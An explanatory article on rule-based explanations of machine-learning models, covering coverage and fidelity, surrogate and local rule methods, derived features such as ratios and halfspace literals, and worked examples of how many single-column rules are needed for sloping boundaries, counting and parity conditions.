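# Rule-based explanations of machine-learning models: from original input features to learned features and symbolic equations

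## What is a rule-based explanation, and what counts as a feature?

A rule-based explanation describes a machine-learning model's behavior with statements of the form "if an input meets these conditions, the model gives this output." The model is a function that a program has fitted to examples. It takes the description of a case, such as a loan application, and returns a prediction, such as "deny". Many accurate models, including neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees, are black boxes, meaning that a person cannot follow the steps from description to prediction. Short collections of if-then rules are white boxes, models whose workings a person can read directly, and are among the oldest in the field. Ryszard Michalski devised AQ, the ancestor of many later rule learners, in the 1960s (Fürnkranz, *Rule Learning in a Nutshell*, 2012).

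The demand for explanations comes largely from the use of models to make decisions about people. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that screened applicants to a London medical school in the 1970s and 1980s. The program did not refer to ethnicity, but it marked down women and ethnic minorities because surnames and places of birth revealed the information. The European Union's data protection regulation, which took effect in May 2018, added legal pressure, although lawyers disagree about how much explanation it requires.

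### Literals, rules and rule sets

A rule has a condition and an output. The condition consists of one or more literals joined by AND, where a literal is a single true-or-false test such as "age > 40". According to Fürnkranz, a literal usually tests whether the value in one column of a table is equal to, above or below a given value. Fürnkranz calls the whole test a "feature", but in most of machine learning a feature is the quantity being tested, here age. Several rules joined by OR make a rule set, which logicians call disjunctive normal form (DNF).

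Suppose that a bank decides on loans with a black box, and that an analyst describes its decisions with this rule set:

deny if (income < 30,000 AND loan > 5,000) OR (age < 25 AND loan > 10,000); otherwise grant.

Here are six invented applicants, with the black box's decision on each and the rule set's.

| Applicant | Age | Income | Loan | Black box | Rule set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 22,000 | 12,000 | deny | deny |
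| B | 45 | 28,000 | 3,000 | grant | grant |
| C | 31 | 26,000 | 9,000 | deny | deny |
| D | 52 | 41,000 | 10,000 | grant | grant |
| E | 23 | 35,000 | 15,000 | deny | deny |
| F | 38 | 60,000 | 40,000 | deny | grant |

Coverage is the share of inputs to which a rule applies. The income rule applies to A and C, so its coverage is 2/6, or 33%. The age rule applies to A and E, so its coverage is also 33%. Together the rules cover three applicants rather than four, because both apply to A.

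Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the explanation gives the same output as the model. The rule set and the black box agree on everyone except F, so fidelity is 5/6, or 83%. Accuracy, by contrast, compares predictions with what really happened. If B takes the loan and never repays it, the black box and the rule set were both wrong about B, but fidelity is still 83%. Some papers score fidelity differently. For yes-or-no predictions, *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) uses the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, and for numerical predictions it uses squared error.

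### Rules that are the model, and rules fitted to a model

If the bank replaced its black box with the rules and used their four literals to decide on loans, the rules would be the model, and there would be no other model for them to be faithful to. While the black box still makes the decisions, the rules are a surrogate, a white-box model fitted to a black box's predictions to explain it. A surrogate can disagree with the black box, as it does for applicant F, whom the bank turns down although the rules would grant the loan.

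White-box rule models include decision lists, decision sets and decision trees. A decision list puts its rules in order and applies the first one whose conditions hold. A decision set leaves its rules unordered, so two rules can apply to the same case and give different predictions, and the model then needs a tie-breaker such as a vote. A decision tree is a flowchart of tests in which every path from top to bottom is a rule, and each case follows exactly one path.

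RIPPER, which Cohen introduced in *Fast Effective Rule Induction* (1995), learns a set of rules one at a time. It adds tests on single columns until the rule covers no counterexamples in one part of the training data, then drops tests that do not improve the rule on the other part. It removes the examples the rule covers before starting the next rule. A final pass revises each rule, taking the others into account. RIPPER's error rate was no higher than that of C4.5rules, an established alternative, on 22 of 37 benchmark problems.

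RIPPER picks the test that looks best at each step, so nobody can tell how far its result is from the best possible rule set. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, solved this problem for decision lists with a program called CORELS. It searches the lists that can be built from a given set of candidate rules and discards every partial list that provably cannot beat the best one so far. It then certifies that no list built from those candidates does better on the training data, with a penalty for length. On criminal records from Broward County, Florida, it returned a list that predicts a new offence within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors, and predicts no new offence for everyone else. All three rules predict "yes", so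 their order makes no difference and the list is also a rule set in the DNF sense. Lists of this kind were about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score. The certificate covers only lists built from the candidate rules, and a better list may need a condition that is not among them.

The classic surrogate is a decision tree. TREPAN, from Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, sends inputs to a neural network and grows a tree that reproduces the network's predictions, rather than learning from the true labels. *Concept Tree* (2019) describes using the black box to make decisions and the tree to explain them.

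A surrogate of this sort is global, meaning it is supposed to hold for every input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, object that a simple model cannot capture everything a complex one does, and that users cannot know where the imitation fails. Their Anchors method is local, meaning it explains one prediction at a time. It generates altered copies of a case and looks for a short rule for which the black box repeats its original prediction on at least 95% of the copies that satisfy the rule (the threshold is adjustable). This share is the rule's precision. Among the rules that pass, the method aims for the one with the largest coverage. Both numbers are computed on the altered copies, so they depend on how the program alters the case. For a model that predicted bad loans on the Lending Club website, one anchor consisted of a single literal, a FICO credit score of 649 or less.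 *MAnchors* (2025), which speeds up the search by reusing earlier rules, keeps the same two measures.

LORE, short for "local rule-based explanations", adds counterfactual rules, which describe changes that would reverse the decision. In *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) use a genetic algorithm to generate artificial neighbours of the case, half with the same decision and half with the opposite one, and fit a small decision tree to them. The case's path through the tree becomes the rule, and nearby paths to the other decision become the counterfactual rules. In their example, a bank refuses a loan of 10,000 to a 22-year-old with no job and no car. The rule is "age ≤ 25 AND no job AND amount > 5,000". One counterfactual is to be over 25 and ask for 5,000 or less, and another is to have a clerk's job and a car.

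A model can have both a global and a local explanation. In a white-box decision set, the full set is the global explanation, and the rule that applies to an applicant is the local one. In a decision list, a rule applies only to cases that no earlier rule matched, so the local explanation must include both the rule that applies and the fact that the earlier ones did not.

### From columns to formulas

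Nearly all the literals so far test one column of a table, such as income, age or prior offences. But a literal only has to be true or false, so it can test any quantity computed from the input. In the loan table, for example, the single literal "loan / income > 0.3" matches the black box on all six invented applicants, including F. Loan and income are original features, which are input variables as the model receives them. Their ratio is a derived feature, which a person, an algorithm or the model itself computes from the original ones.

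Body mass index, a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in metres, is a more familiar example of a derived feature. Doctors commonly use 30 as the threshold for obesity, so "weight / height² ≥ 30" is a single literal on that feature.

No finite rule set with separate thresholds on weight and height can state this condition exactly. On a chart with height along the bottom and weight up the side, every threshold is a vertical or horizontal line. A finite number of thresholds therefore divides the chart into a finite number of rectangles, and a rule set must give the same answer everywhere inside a rectangle, however it combines its literals. But the line on which the index equals 30 is a rising curve, through 76.8 kg at 1.60 m, 86.7 kg at 1.70 m and 97.2 kg at 1.80 m, so it passes through the inside of some rectangles, which then contain people on both sides of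 it. For example, the rule "height between 1.70 and 1.80 m AND weight ≥ 92 kg" misses someone of 1.71 m and 90 kg, whose index is 30.8, and includes someone of 1.79 m and 93 kg, whose index is 29.0. Adding thresholds can make such errors smaller but cannot eliminate them.

Rules of this kind can reproduce the condition exactly only when measurements are rounded. If a clinic records height in whole centimetres, there are only 51 possible heights from 1.50 to 2.00 m, and 51 rules such as "height ≤ 1.70 m AND weight ≥ 86.7 kg" match the condition perfectly for everyone in that range. Together, these rules use 102 literals to replace one.

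Derived features differ in where they come from, and it helps to think of them as a scale.

| Level | Who or what supplies the feature | A literal for the body-mass example |
|---|---|---|
| Original input | the data, as the model receives it | weight ≥ 95 kg |
| Fixed transformation | a person, by a formula chosen in advance | weight / height² ≥ 30 |
| Learned combination | an algorithm, which picks the weights from data | weight − 102 × height ≥ −86.7 |
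| Unit inside the model | the model's own intermediate computation | unit 17 is active above 0.6 |
| Named concept | people, who name a property for a model to detect | "obese" is true |
| Formula | a search over mathematical expressions | weight / height² ≥ 30, found and not given |

The learned combination in the table is a halfspace literal, a condition that a weighted sum of inputs exceeds a threshold. Rules with such literals are called oblique rules because their boundaries can slope, whereas the boundary of an ordinary threshold must be vertical or horizontal. The numbers in the table come from the tangent to the body-mass curve at 1.70 m, which stays within 1.2 kg of the curve between 1.50 and 1.90 m. In *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*, Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025) give "0.3 · age + 0.7 · blood pressure" above a threshold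 as an example, and they also allow conditions that measure how similar a case is to a reference case. Some familiar methods already allow features at this level. LORE accepts any decision tree learner, including one with oblique splits, and TREPAN's trees use m-of-n tests, which hold when at least m of n listed conditions hold.

A hidden predicate is a condition that a unit inside a network is active above some value. For example, a network that predicts diabetes from weight and height might well contain a unit that tracks something close to body mass index, but the unit will be identified only by a number. Grounding means finding out what the unit stands for, in terms of the input or in words. Until somebody has done that, the rule "if unit 17 > 0.6, predict diabetes" is well formed, but nobody can understand it. Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) draw the same lesson in *The Need for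 Interpretable Features* from building systems for working professionals. They found that even a plain regression can be impossible to understand if its features are impossible to understand.

For a named concept, people first choose the word, such as "obese" for a patient or "has wings" for a photograph, and a model then learns to detect the property. Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues use "concept" more broadly, for the smallest unit that means something to the user, so a column such as age is also a concept. Formulas come from a search called symbolic regression. They differ from fixed transformations only in that a search rather than a person found them, since a successful search on weight and height would return the same ratio that doctors already use.

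Where a quantity sits on the scale depends on the model as well as on the quantity. The FICO score in the Lending Club rule is an original feature because the model receives it as an input, even though a credit-scoring formula has already computed it from the borrower's history. Body-mass index would likewise be an original feature if a hospital table included it as a column. For images and text, the features at the bottom of the scale are not the most readable. A single pixel means nothing to a person, so Ribeiro and colleagues wrote their image rules in terms of superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels grouped by a segmentation program. For a film-review model that worked on numerical encodings of sentences, their rules referred to the words present, such as "not" and "bad".

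The levels can also be combined. Taking logarithms turns the body-mass condition into log(weight) − 2 × log(height) ≥ log(30), which is a threshold on a weighted sum. A program that can learn only halfspace literals could not express this condition exactly using the raw columns, but it could do so in one literal if the two columns were first replaced with their logarithms.

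## Why do most rule-based methods use only the original features?

Most rule learners use conditions that compare one column with one value, although rules could test much more. *Towards consistency of rule-based explainer and black box model* (Kozielski, Sikora and Wawrowski, 2024) uses only such conditions to explain black-box models on 30 tabular datasets. Some reasons for this restriction are good, and others are mostly convention.

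### Conditions that people can read and check

Columns in a table usually have names and units. A loan officer knows what "income" means and which document would prove it. A rule such as "accounts ≥ 7 AND debt > $1,000", an example from *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation* (Dash, Günlük and Wei, 2018), can therefore be understood without defining its terms. Derived features often need an explanation. The sum 0.3 × age + 0.7 × blood pressure, for example, adds years to millimetres of mercury, and doctors don't normally give patients such a number. In *A System for Induction of Oblique Decision Trees*, Murthy, Kasif and Salzberg favour weighted sums of this kind, but they concede that a tree with fewer leaves can still contain more information because each of its tests is more complicated.

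A person can also check a condition on an original feature against a single case. For example, a loan applicant can use a payslip to check whether their income is below 30,000, but would need access to the network to check whether unit 17 has an activation above 0.6.

In lending, using the original features also helps meet a legal requirement. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating and requires them to give reasons for rejecting an application (Ramon, Martens and colleagues, 2021, *Metafeatures-Based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data*). The act requires these reasons to be specific, and under Regulation B, the federal rule that implements it, saying only that the applicant's credit score was too low has long been insufficient. A lender whose rule tests income or length of employment can give that as a specific reason.

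But the law also lets lenders cite reasons that combine columns. The sample notice that accompanies Regulation B has long listed "excessive obligations in relation to income", which is a ratio of two columns. A notice that cited unit 17 would presumably fail, because the applicant would learn nothing about the application from it. The legal argument is therefore much stronger against features that nobody can name than against familiar combinations.

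A condition that uses a named feature also may not explain much. Ramon and colleagues describe a model that predicted personal traits from the Facebook pages people had liked. Liking the page "Curly Fries" was one of the best predictors of high intelligence. Anyone can read that condition, but users had liked an average of only 170 of the 55,814 pages, so a rule about any one page applies to few people.

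### The size of the search

Suppose a table has 20 numerical columns and a learner tries 10 thresholds on each. That makes 20 × 10 = 200 candidate literals, counting only "above the threshold". If the learner can also test the sum, difference, product or ratio of any two columns, the four operations on 190 pairs add 760 quantities to the original 20. Applying the same operations to pairs of those 780 quantities gives more than a million.

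| What a literal can test | Quantities | Literals | Possible rules with three literals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One column | 20 | 200 | 1.3 million |
| One column, or two columns combined | 780 | 7,800 | 79 billion |
| The above, or any two of them combined | 1.2 million | 12 million | 3 × 10²⁰ |

The last row includes some duplicates, such as (a + b) − b, but they account for only part of the growth. Even the first row has too many rules to search by brute force once rules can have any length. According to *Interpretable and Fair Boolean Rule Sets via Column Generation* (2021), d yes-or-no features allow up to 2^d − 1 rules, which is about 10⁶⁰ for 200 literals.

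Weighted sums are harder still, because their weights can take any value. Murthy and colleagues count the ways a single test can split a set of examples in two. With n examples and d columns, thresholds on single columns give n × d ways, while weighted sums give up to 2^d × C(n, d), where C(n, d) is the number of ways to choose d examples out of n. For 100 examples and 20 columns, that is 2,000 ways for thresholds and up to 5.6 × 10²⁶ for weighted sums. A program can try all 2,000 thresholds and keep the best. Murthy and colleagues cite a 1992 proof by Heath that finding the weighted sum with the fewest errors is NP-hard, which means that any method guaranteed to find it probably takes exponential time.

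A large search also finds literals that fit the data by chance. If a literal is true or false at random for each of 20 patients, it has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching all 20 diagnoses. A perfect match is very unlikely among 200 such literals, but we should expect about a dozen among 12 million.

These objections apply to exhaustive search, but there are other ways to search. Murthy and colleagues' system, OC1, starts with the best single-column test, adjusts one weight at a time, and makes a random jump when it gets stuck. It keeps the single-column test if it finds nothing better. Its worst-case running time is greater than an ordinary tree learner's by a factor that grows only with the logarithm of the number of examples. However, OC1 does not guarantee that its weighted sum is the best one.

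### Literals fixed before learning starts

Many algorithms cannot invent literals. *Differentiable Rule Induction with Learned Relational Features* (Kusters, Kim and colleagues, 2022) notes that most rule learners, including RIPPER, CORELS and BRCG (Dash and colleagues), assume a list of literals written by hand or made by discretizing the columns beforehand.

BRCG shows why a designer might use only the original features. It first converts every column into yes-or-no features. For a numerical column, it takes the deciles, the nine values that split the data into ten equal parts, and makes a literal for each side of each decile. It then starts with a small collection of rules and alternates between two steps. In the first, it finds the best weighted mix of the rules collected so far, within a limit on total complexity. In the second, it looks for the missing rule that would improve the mix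 most and adds it. When no missing rule would help, the program has taken account of every possible rule without listing them all, and it can calculate how far its final rule set could be from the best one.

The search for a missing rule has one on-off variable per literal. A ratio that isn't on the list of literals has no variable, so the program cannot choose it. The list cannot grow much before the guarantee is lost. Dash and colleagues can run the full method on datasets with fewer than a couple of thousand examples and a few hundred literals. Twenty numerical columns yield 360 literals, which is about the size the full method can handle, but the 780 quantities in the second row of the table would yield 14,040. For large problems, the program samples examples and literals at random, and the guarantee no longer holds.

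CORELS has the same limitation. In the reoffending example of Angelino and colleagues, age bands such as 18 to 20 existed before the search began.

Learners that grow one rule at a time can choose thresholds during learning, so only the form of the condition is fixed in advance. RIPPER does this, and so does the program of Kozielski and colleagues. Their program sorts a feature's values among the examples that the unfinished rule still covers, and tries the midpoint between each neighbouring pair.

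An analyst can avoid the restriction by adding a loan-to-income column before learning starts, but must guess which ratio will be useful. According to Kusters and colleagues, the main difficulty in learning literals is getting feedback from the rules that will use them.

### Methods that can only query the model

An outsider who wants to explain a company's model can often send it inputs and read its outputs, but cannot see its hidden units. Methods that need only inputs and outputs work on almost any model. Ribeiro and colleagues applied Anchors to an ensemble of 400 decision trees, an image classifier and an English-to-Portuguese translation system. A method that read internal units would have had to handle three different internal structures.

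This is a decisive reason to leave hidden units out of the rules, but not to leave out ratios or sums, since anyone who can send an income and a loan amount to a model can also divide one by the other. Ribeiro and colleagues insist that rules should use features that make sense to people, even when the model uses different ones.

### Looking inside, then translating back

Researchers call methods that read hidden units decompositional and methods that only query the model pedagogical. Most decompositional methods use the hidden units in intermediate steps but remove them from the final rules.

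The clearest example is *DeepRED* (Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, 2016), which extended an earlier method for networks with one hidden layer to networks with several. Zilke and colleagues hoped that extracting rules would help to discover "hidden features", useful combinations that are not present in the plain input. DeepRED first fits a decision tree that predicts the network's output from the units in the last hidden layer. For each condition in that tree, such as "unit 2 > 0.5", it fits another tree that predicts from the layer before whether the condition holds. It repeats this until it reaches the inputs. Finally, it merges the trees, replacing conditions on each layer with conditions on the one before and deleting combinations that can never be true.

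To illustrate one such replacement, suppose a tiny network takes only income and loan, in thousands, and has one hidden unit, h = loan − 0.3 × income. It outputs "deny" whenever h is above 0. Here are the six loan applicants from the earlier example.

| Applicant | Income | Loan | h | h > 0? | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22 | 12 | 5.4 | yes | deny |
| B | 28 | 3 | −5.4 | no | grant |
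| C | 26 | 9 | 1.2 | yes | deny |
| D | 41 | 10 | −2.3 | no | grant |
| E | 35 | 15 | 4.5 | yes | deny |
| F | 60 | 40 | 22.0 | yes | deny |

The method first looks for a rule that predicts the output from h. Any threshold between −2.3 and 1.2 works on these applicants, so the method can use "deny if h > 0". This rule is exact, but it uses a hidden unit.

Next, the method fits a tree that predicts the "h > 0?" column from income and loan. The best first test is "loan > 11", which picks out A, E and F. Among the other three, "income ≤ 27" separates C from B and D. So h > 0 becomes "loan > 11 OR (loan ≤ 11 AND income ≤ 27)".

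Substituting this into the first rule gives the final explanation: deny if the loan is above 11,000, or if the loan is at most 11,000 and income is at most 27,000. The explanation no longer contains the hidden unit, and its fidelity on the six applicants is 100%. But if a new applicant earns 60,000 and wants 12,000, h is 12 − 18 = −6, so the network grants the loan, while the extracted rules deny it. The rules replace the network's sloping boundary with two rectangles, which are wrong in places where there were no applicants.

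The replacement can even use a feature that has no effect on the network's output. If age had been a third input with a weight of zero, the tree would have chosen "age ≤ 41.5", because the four rejected applicants are all 38 or younger and the other two are 45 and 52. This rule would match the network on all six applicants. Hemker, Shams and Jamnik (2023) warn in *CGXplain* that this can happen whenever features are related.

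The number of rules can grow rapidly as layers are added. If a rule has three conditions on hidden units and each condition turns into four rules about the layer below, merging them gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 rules, and the next layer multiplies them again. *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) avoids this with a method called ECLAIRE. For every hidden layer, ECLAIRE learns rules that predict the network's output from that layer's units. It then treats each rule's whole condition as a single yes-or-no label and learns to predict that label directly from the inputs. The number of rules adds rather than multiplies because ECLAIRE never splits the condition up, and it can process all the layers in parallel because it skips the layers in between.

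ECLAIRE's final rules still compare one input with one threshold. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues say they chose this form to stay in line with earlier decompositional methods, so they follow a convention without arguing for it.

CGXPLAIN, the method of Hemker and colleagues, relies less on the hidden layers. It first uses BRCG's search method to fit rules to the network's outputs alone. It then uses each hidden layer to predict where those rules go wrong, translates the resulting corrections directly into input conditions, and keeps a correction only if it raises fidelity. The tiny network shows why this translation commonly introduces error. Hemker and colleagues say it always does, because the inputs cannot represent every hidden layer perfectly, but a unit that responds to a single column could translate exactly. On one simple artificial task, CGXPLAIN kept no corrections, so using the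 hidden layers did not improve the rules.

*NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) groups ECLAIRE and CGXPLAIN with the layer-by-layer methods, but only DeepRED and its close relatives work that way. Its criticism that existing methods mostly suit small, fully connected networks is fairer. More expressive conditions do not necessarily make the translation work either. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) describes hidden features with m-of-n rules, the kind TREPAN uses, and reports that for internal layers there is often no rule that is both simple enough and accurate enough.

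### Small tables as test cases

Researchers rarely had reason to notice the restriction, because they mostly tested their methods on tables suited to rules that use only the original features. Ramon and colleagues note that most work on rule extraction used datasets with at most about 50 features from the UCI repository, a public collection of benchmarks. These datasets tend to have meaningful columns that were chosen for their relevance.

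Single-column conditions do well on such data. Dash and colleagues compared BRCG with a random forest, a large ensemble of trees included as an uninterpretable benchmark for accuracy, on 15 UCI datasets. BRCG's rules were more accurate on five datasets and at most 3.6 percentage points less accurate on the rest. Those results would have given researchers little reason to look for ratios.

There were exceptions. Zilke and colleagues tested DeepRED on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. They also created a dataset whose correct answers depended partly on whether the value in one column was greater than the value in another. They did this because such comparisons are hard for decision trees.

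### Exceptions, old and new

The restriction has never been universal. Breiman and colleagues described decision trees that test weighted sums of columns in their 1984 book on CART, a founding work on tree learning. By the early 1990s other researchers had built trees that tested logical combinations of columns, and TREPAN later used m-of-n conditions. Anchors uses words and image patches. In one experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues also let the rules test the grammatical category of neighbouring words. They found, for example, that a language program labelled "play" as a noun when the previous word was a determiner, such as "a". The grammatical category does not appear in the sentence itself, so it is a fully derived feature.

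*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, September 2026) explains neural networks with conditions that compare a feature either with a constant or with another feature. A condition can also multiply a feature by a coefficient or raise it to a power. "Loan > 0.3 × income" is therefore a single condition, and it describes exactly what the tiny network does. A condition cannot add several features together, so the grammar covers only some halfspace literals.

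NeuroRule handles the larger search with an evolutionary algorithm. It maintains a population of 100 rule sets, recombines and randomly alters them for 200 generations, and favours those whose outputs match the network's most often. An optional second goal favours rule sets with fewer conditions. The method only needs to query the network. In one experiment, Kodavanti and colleagues replaced the training data with random inputs generated within each column's range. The resulting rules were usually less accurate, probably because the network was unreliable in regions where the training data contained few cases.

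Kodavanti and colleagues tested the system on three medical tables, covering breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes, and reported the rules' accuracy rather than their fidelity. In one breast cancer test on patients with extreme measurements, the rules were right 90.9% of the time and the network 75.9%. They take such results as a sign that the rules generalize better, and they may well be right. But the rules and the network must have disagreed on at least 15% of those patients, so the rules' fidelity to the network was at most 85% in that test. The tables had named columns, like those in most earlier tests, and Kodavanti and colleagues leave images, language and embeddings (the lists of numbers with which models represent things such as words) to future work.

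## What does that restriction cost?

On small benchmark tables, rules that test one column at a time do nearly as well as a large ensemble of trees. They do much worse when a model's output depends on several inputs together, because a boundary that can be written in one line can take dozens or thousands of rules to express. Sparse inputs such as words are a separate problem because each condition applies to very few cases.

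### A sloping boundary

Suppose a model takes two inputs, x and y, both between 0 and 1, and outputs "yes" whenever x + y > 1. The possible inputs form a square, with x along the bottom and y up the side. The boundary is the diagonal from top left to bottom right, and the "yes" region is the triangle above it. If the inputs are spread evenly over the square, the share that a rule set gets wrong is the area where it disagrees with the model.

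Each rule has the form "if x > a AND y > b, then yes". It covers the rectangle from the point (a, b) to the top right corner of the square.

Suppose first that no rule may cover a point below the diagonal. Then a + b must be at least 1, and the rectangle is largest when (a, b) lies on the diagonal. Three such rules could have corners at (0.25, 0.75), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.75, 0.25). Together, their rectangles have a staircase-shaped lower edge that touches the diagonal at those three points. The rules miss four triangles between the staircase and the diagonal. Each is 0.25 wide and 0.25 high, so its area is 0.25²/2, or about 0.031. The rules therefore miss 12.5% of all inputs, which is a quarter of the inputs that should get a "yes".

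In general, k rules leave k + 1 triangles, whose widths add up to 1. A triangle of width w has an area of w²/2, so the best staircase is the one with the smallest sum of squared widths. That means equal widths. If two neighbouring triangles have widths of 0.1 and 0.3, their squares add up to 0.10, but moving the corner between them to the midpoint gives two widths of 0.2 and a sum of 0.08. With every width equal to 1/(k + 1), the missed area is

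(k + 1) × ½ × 1/(k + 1)² = 1 / (2(k + 1)).

An error of 1% therefore takes 49 rules. The mirror image of this problem comes up in optimization with two competing goals, where the rectangles start from the bottom left corner and lie under the diagonal. Emmerich (2026) proves in *The Magnitude of Dominated Sets* that equal spacing is the unique best choice in that version.

Now suppose that the rules may make errors on both sides. Moving the corners slightly below the diagonal makes the staircase cross the line instead of only touching it. Each rule's horizontal step then creates two triangles. To the left of the crossing the rule covers some points that should get a "no", and to the right it misses some that should get a "yes". One more triangle lies at the far left, where no rule applies. This makes 2k + 1 triangles, whose widths again add up to 1, so the smallest possible error is

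(2k + 1) × ½ × 1/(2k + 1)² = 1 / (2(2k + 1)).

For example, the best single rule is "x > 1/3 AND y > 1/3", which is wrong on one input in six. If the rule must not cover any "no" points, the best is "x > 1/2 AND y > 1/2", which is wrong on one in four.

| Largest acceptable error | Rules needed, no false "yes" | Rules needed, errors on both sides | Halfspace literals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 2 | 1 |
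| 5% | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 1% | 49 | 25 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 499 | 250 | 1 |

The halfspace literal "x + y > 1" makes no errors. The gap widens with more inputs. With three inputs the boundary is a plane rather than a line, so halving the step width, which halves the error, takes about four times as many rules. With ten inputs, it takes roughly 2⁹, or 512, times as many.

These figures depend on the inputs being evenly spread. If no input has a sum between 0.9 and 1.1, five rules with corners evenly spaced from (0.1, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.1) match the model on every input. The staircase still cuts across the diagonal, but only where there are no inputs. This is one reason single-column rules are often accurate enough on real tables.

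Murthy and colleagues, who describe the "staircase-like structure" of single-column trees, also measured the restriction's effect on real data. They ran their program OC1 on six datasets, once with weighted sums allowed and once with single columns only. On one dataset, the trees classified 4,192 faint objects in astronomical images as stars or galaxies. The average tree had 13 leaves with weighted sums and 29 without. Each leaf corresponds to one rule, so the restriction roughly doubled the number of rules, far less than the 49-to-1 ratio of the diagonal. C4.5, another single-column program, produced 78 leaves, though some of the difference from OC1 presumably comes from how the two programs prune their trees. OC1's accuracy on the astronomical images was 95.0% with weighted sums and 94.0% without. Across the six datasets, the restriction lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 2.0 percentage points.

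A learner also has to find the sloping boundary before it can reduce the number of rules. In one of Murthy and colleagues' artificial tests, the class depended on whether the sum of five inputs was less than the sum of five others, so a tree with two leaves could have classified every example correctly. Without random restarts or jumps, OC1 produced trees with 67 leaves on average and an accuracy of 89.8%. With 20 of each, its trees still had 14 leaves. It found the correct boundary consistently only when allowed 200 random jumps.

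### Counting and parity

Yes-or-no inputs have no slopes, but they can require even more rules. For example, a rule set in DNF needs 6,435 rules to express "at least 8 of these 15 statements are true", one for every group of eight statements.

No other rule set can avoid this. When exactly eight statements are true, some rule must cover that case, and that rule must require all eight. If it left one out, it would wrongly cover the case in which that statement is false and only seven are true. A rule that requires these eight statements cannot cover a case in which a different eight are true, so every group of eight needs its own rule. Blais and Tan (2013), in *Approximating Boolean functions with depth-2 circuits*, credit the general result to Quine (1954). They add that among conditions that never switch from true to false when another statement becomes true, none needs a larger rule set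 than this one.

One counting literal, "the number of true statements is at least 8", replaces all 6,435 rules. It is an m-of-n test, like those in TREPAN, and also a halfspace literal with every weight equal to 1.

People often use "at least k of n" conditions. The American Psychiatric Association's checklist for major depression requires at least five of nine symptoms, including low mood or loss of interest. Expressing this without counting takes 105 rules with five literals each. With a counting literal, it takes two rules: "at least five symptoms AND low mood" and "at least five symptoms AND loss of interest".

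Parity, the condition that an odd number of statements are true, is the worst case for DNF. Changing the truth of any one statement changes the answer. If a rule does not test some statement, it covers pairs of cases that differ only in that statement, and it is wrong about one case in each pair. So every rule must test all n statements and can cover only one case. Half of the 2ⁿ possible cases have an odd number of true statements, so parity needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ rules with n literals each, or 16,384 rules for 15 statements. Blais and Tan attribute this result to Lupanov, along with the fact that no condition on n statements needs more rules.

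Parity is also hard to learn step by step. Whichever statement a learner tests first, half of the cases where it is true are still odd, so no first test appears to help.

Different derived features shorten the rules for parity by different amounts. With counting literals, 15 statements take eight rules, one for each odd count from 1 to 15. *An Empirical Investigation into Deep and Shallow Rule Learning* (Beck and Fürnkranz, 2021) instead defines intermediate conditions, in an example with five statements. The first condition is true when the fourth and fifth statements are both true or both false. The next combines that result with the third statement, and so on. This takes eight rules instead of 16, and would take 28 for 15 statements. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) uses the same example to argue that the structured version is also much easier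 to understand, which seems likely, although a proof about size cannot establish it.

These figures are for exact rules, but an explanation can usually tolerate some error. For counting, Blais and Tan cite a proof that with any fixed error rate, the number of rules need only grow exponentially with the square root of n, rather than with n itself. Allowing error helps less with parity. For 20 statements, an exact rule set needs 524,288 rules. Blais and Tan's construction gets 90% of cases right with 65,536, and they prove that at least one rule in any such set must have 16 literals or more. Few real decisions flip whenever any one input changes, so parity is best read as a worst case.

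### Inputs that are nearly always absent

Rules about words or liked pages can cover too few cases even when their conditions have the right form. The Facebook users in the earlier example had liked an average of 170 out of 55,814 pages, so an average page had likes from 0.3% of users. A rule that requires a like for such a page can cover at most 0.3% of users, and 32 such rules, the most that Ramon and colleagues allow in an explanation, would cover at most about 10%.

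Adding literals to a rule reduces its coverage further. If likes were independent, only about one user in 108,000 would have liked two given average pages. Real likes cluster, so the overlap would be larger, but a rule with two conditions still can't cover more users than either condition alone. The opposite literal, "has not liked this page", covers 99.7% of users, so we learn almost nothing about a user from it.

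Using a dataset of 100,000 Flickr pictures, Ramon and colleagues trained a model to predict which pictures would attract many comments. The data had 190,991 features, and 99.99% of the values were zero. They set the model to answer "yes" for about 37% of pictures. Rules that used the original features agreed with the model 63.2% of the time, about what a single rule that always answers "no" would achieve. The F1 score for the "yes" answers was below 1%, so the rules found almost none of them. Metafeatures, which group many sparse features into one, are meant to address this problem.

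Choosing the original features more carefully helps somewhat. A common way to explain a linear model is to list the features with the largest weights, but a feature can have a very large weight and rarely occur. *Explaining Classification Models Built on High-Dimensional Sparse Data* (Moeyersoms, d'Alessandro and Provost, 2016) tested two rankings designed to deal with this, which explained twice as many predictions with the same number of listed features. But doubling a coverage of 0.3% gives only 0.6%, so a short list of pages will still leave the predictions for most users unexplained.

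### Correct rules that say little

Rules about words and pixels have difficulties besides coverage. For a model that reads handwritten digits, the rule "if the centre pixel is inked, the digit is not a 0" is nearly always right when the digits are well centred, because a 0 has a hole in the middle. But the rule does not mention the hole, which is a relation among dozens of pixels, so the reader has to infer it. If the writer puts the same 0 a little to the left, the centre pixel may fall on its right-hand stroke, and the rule fails although the digit has not changed. In a photograph, the same dark pixel might belong to a pupil, a tyre or a shadow.

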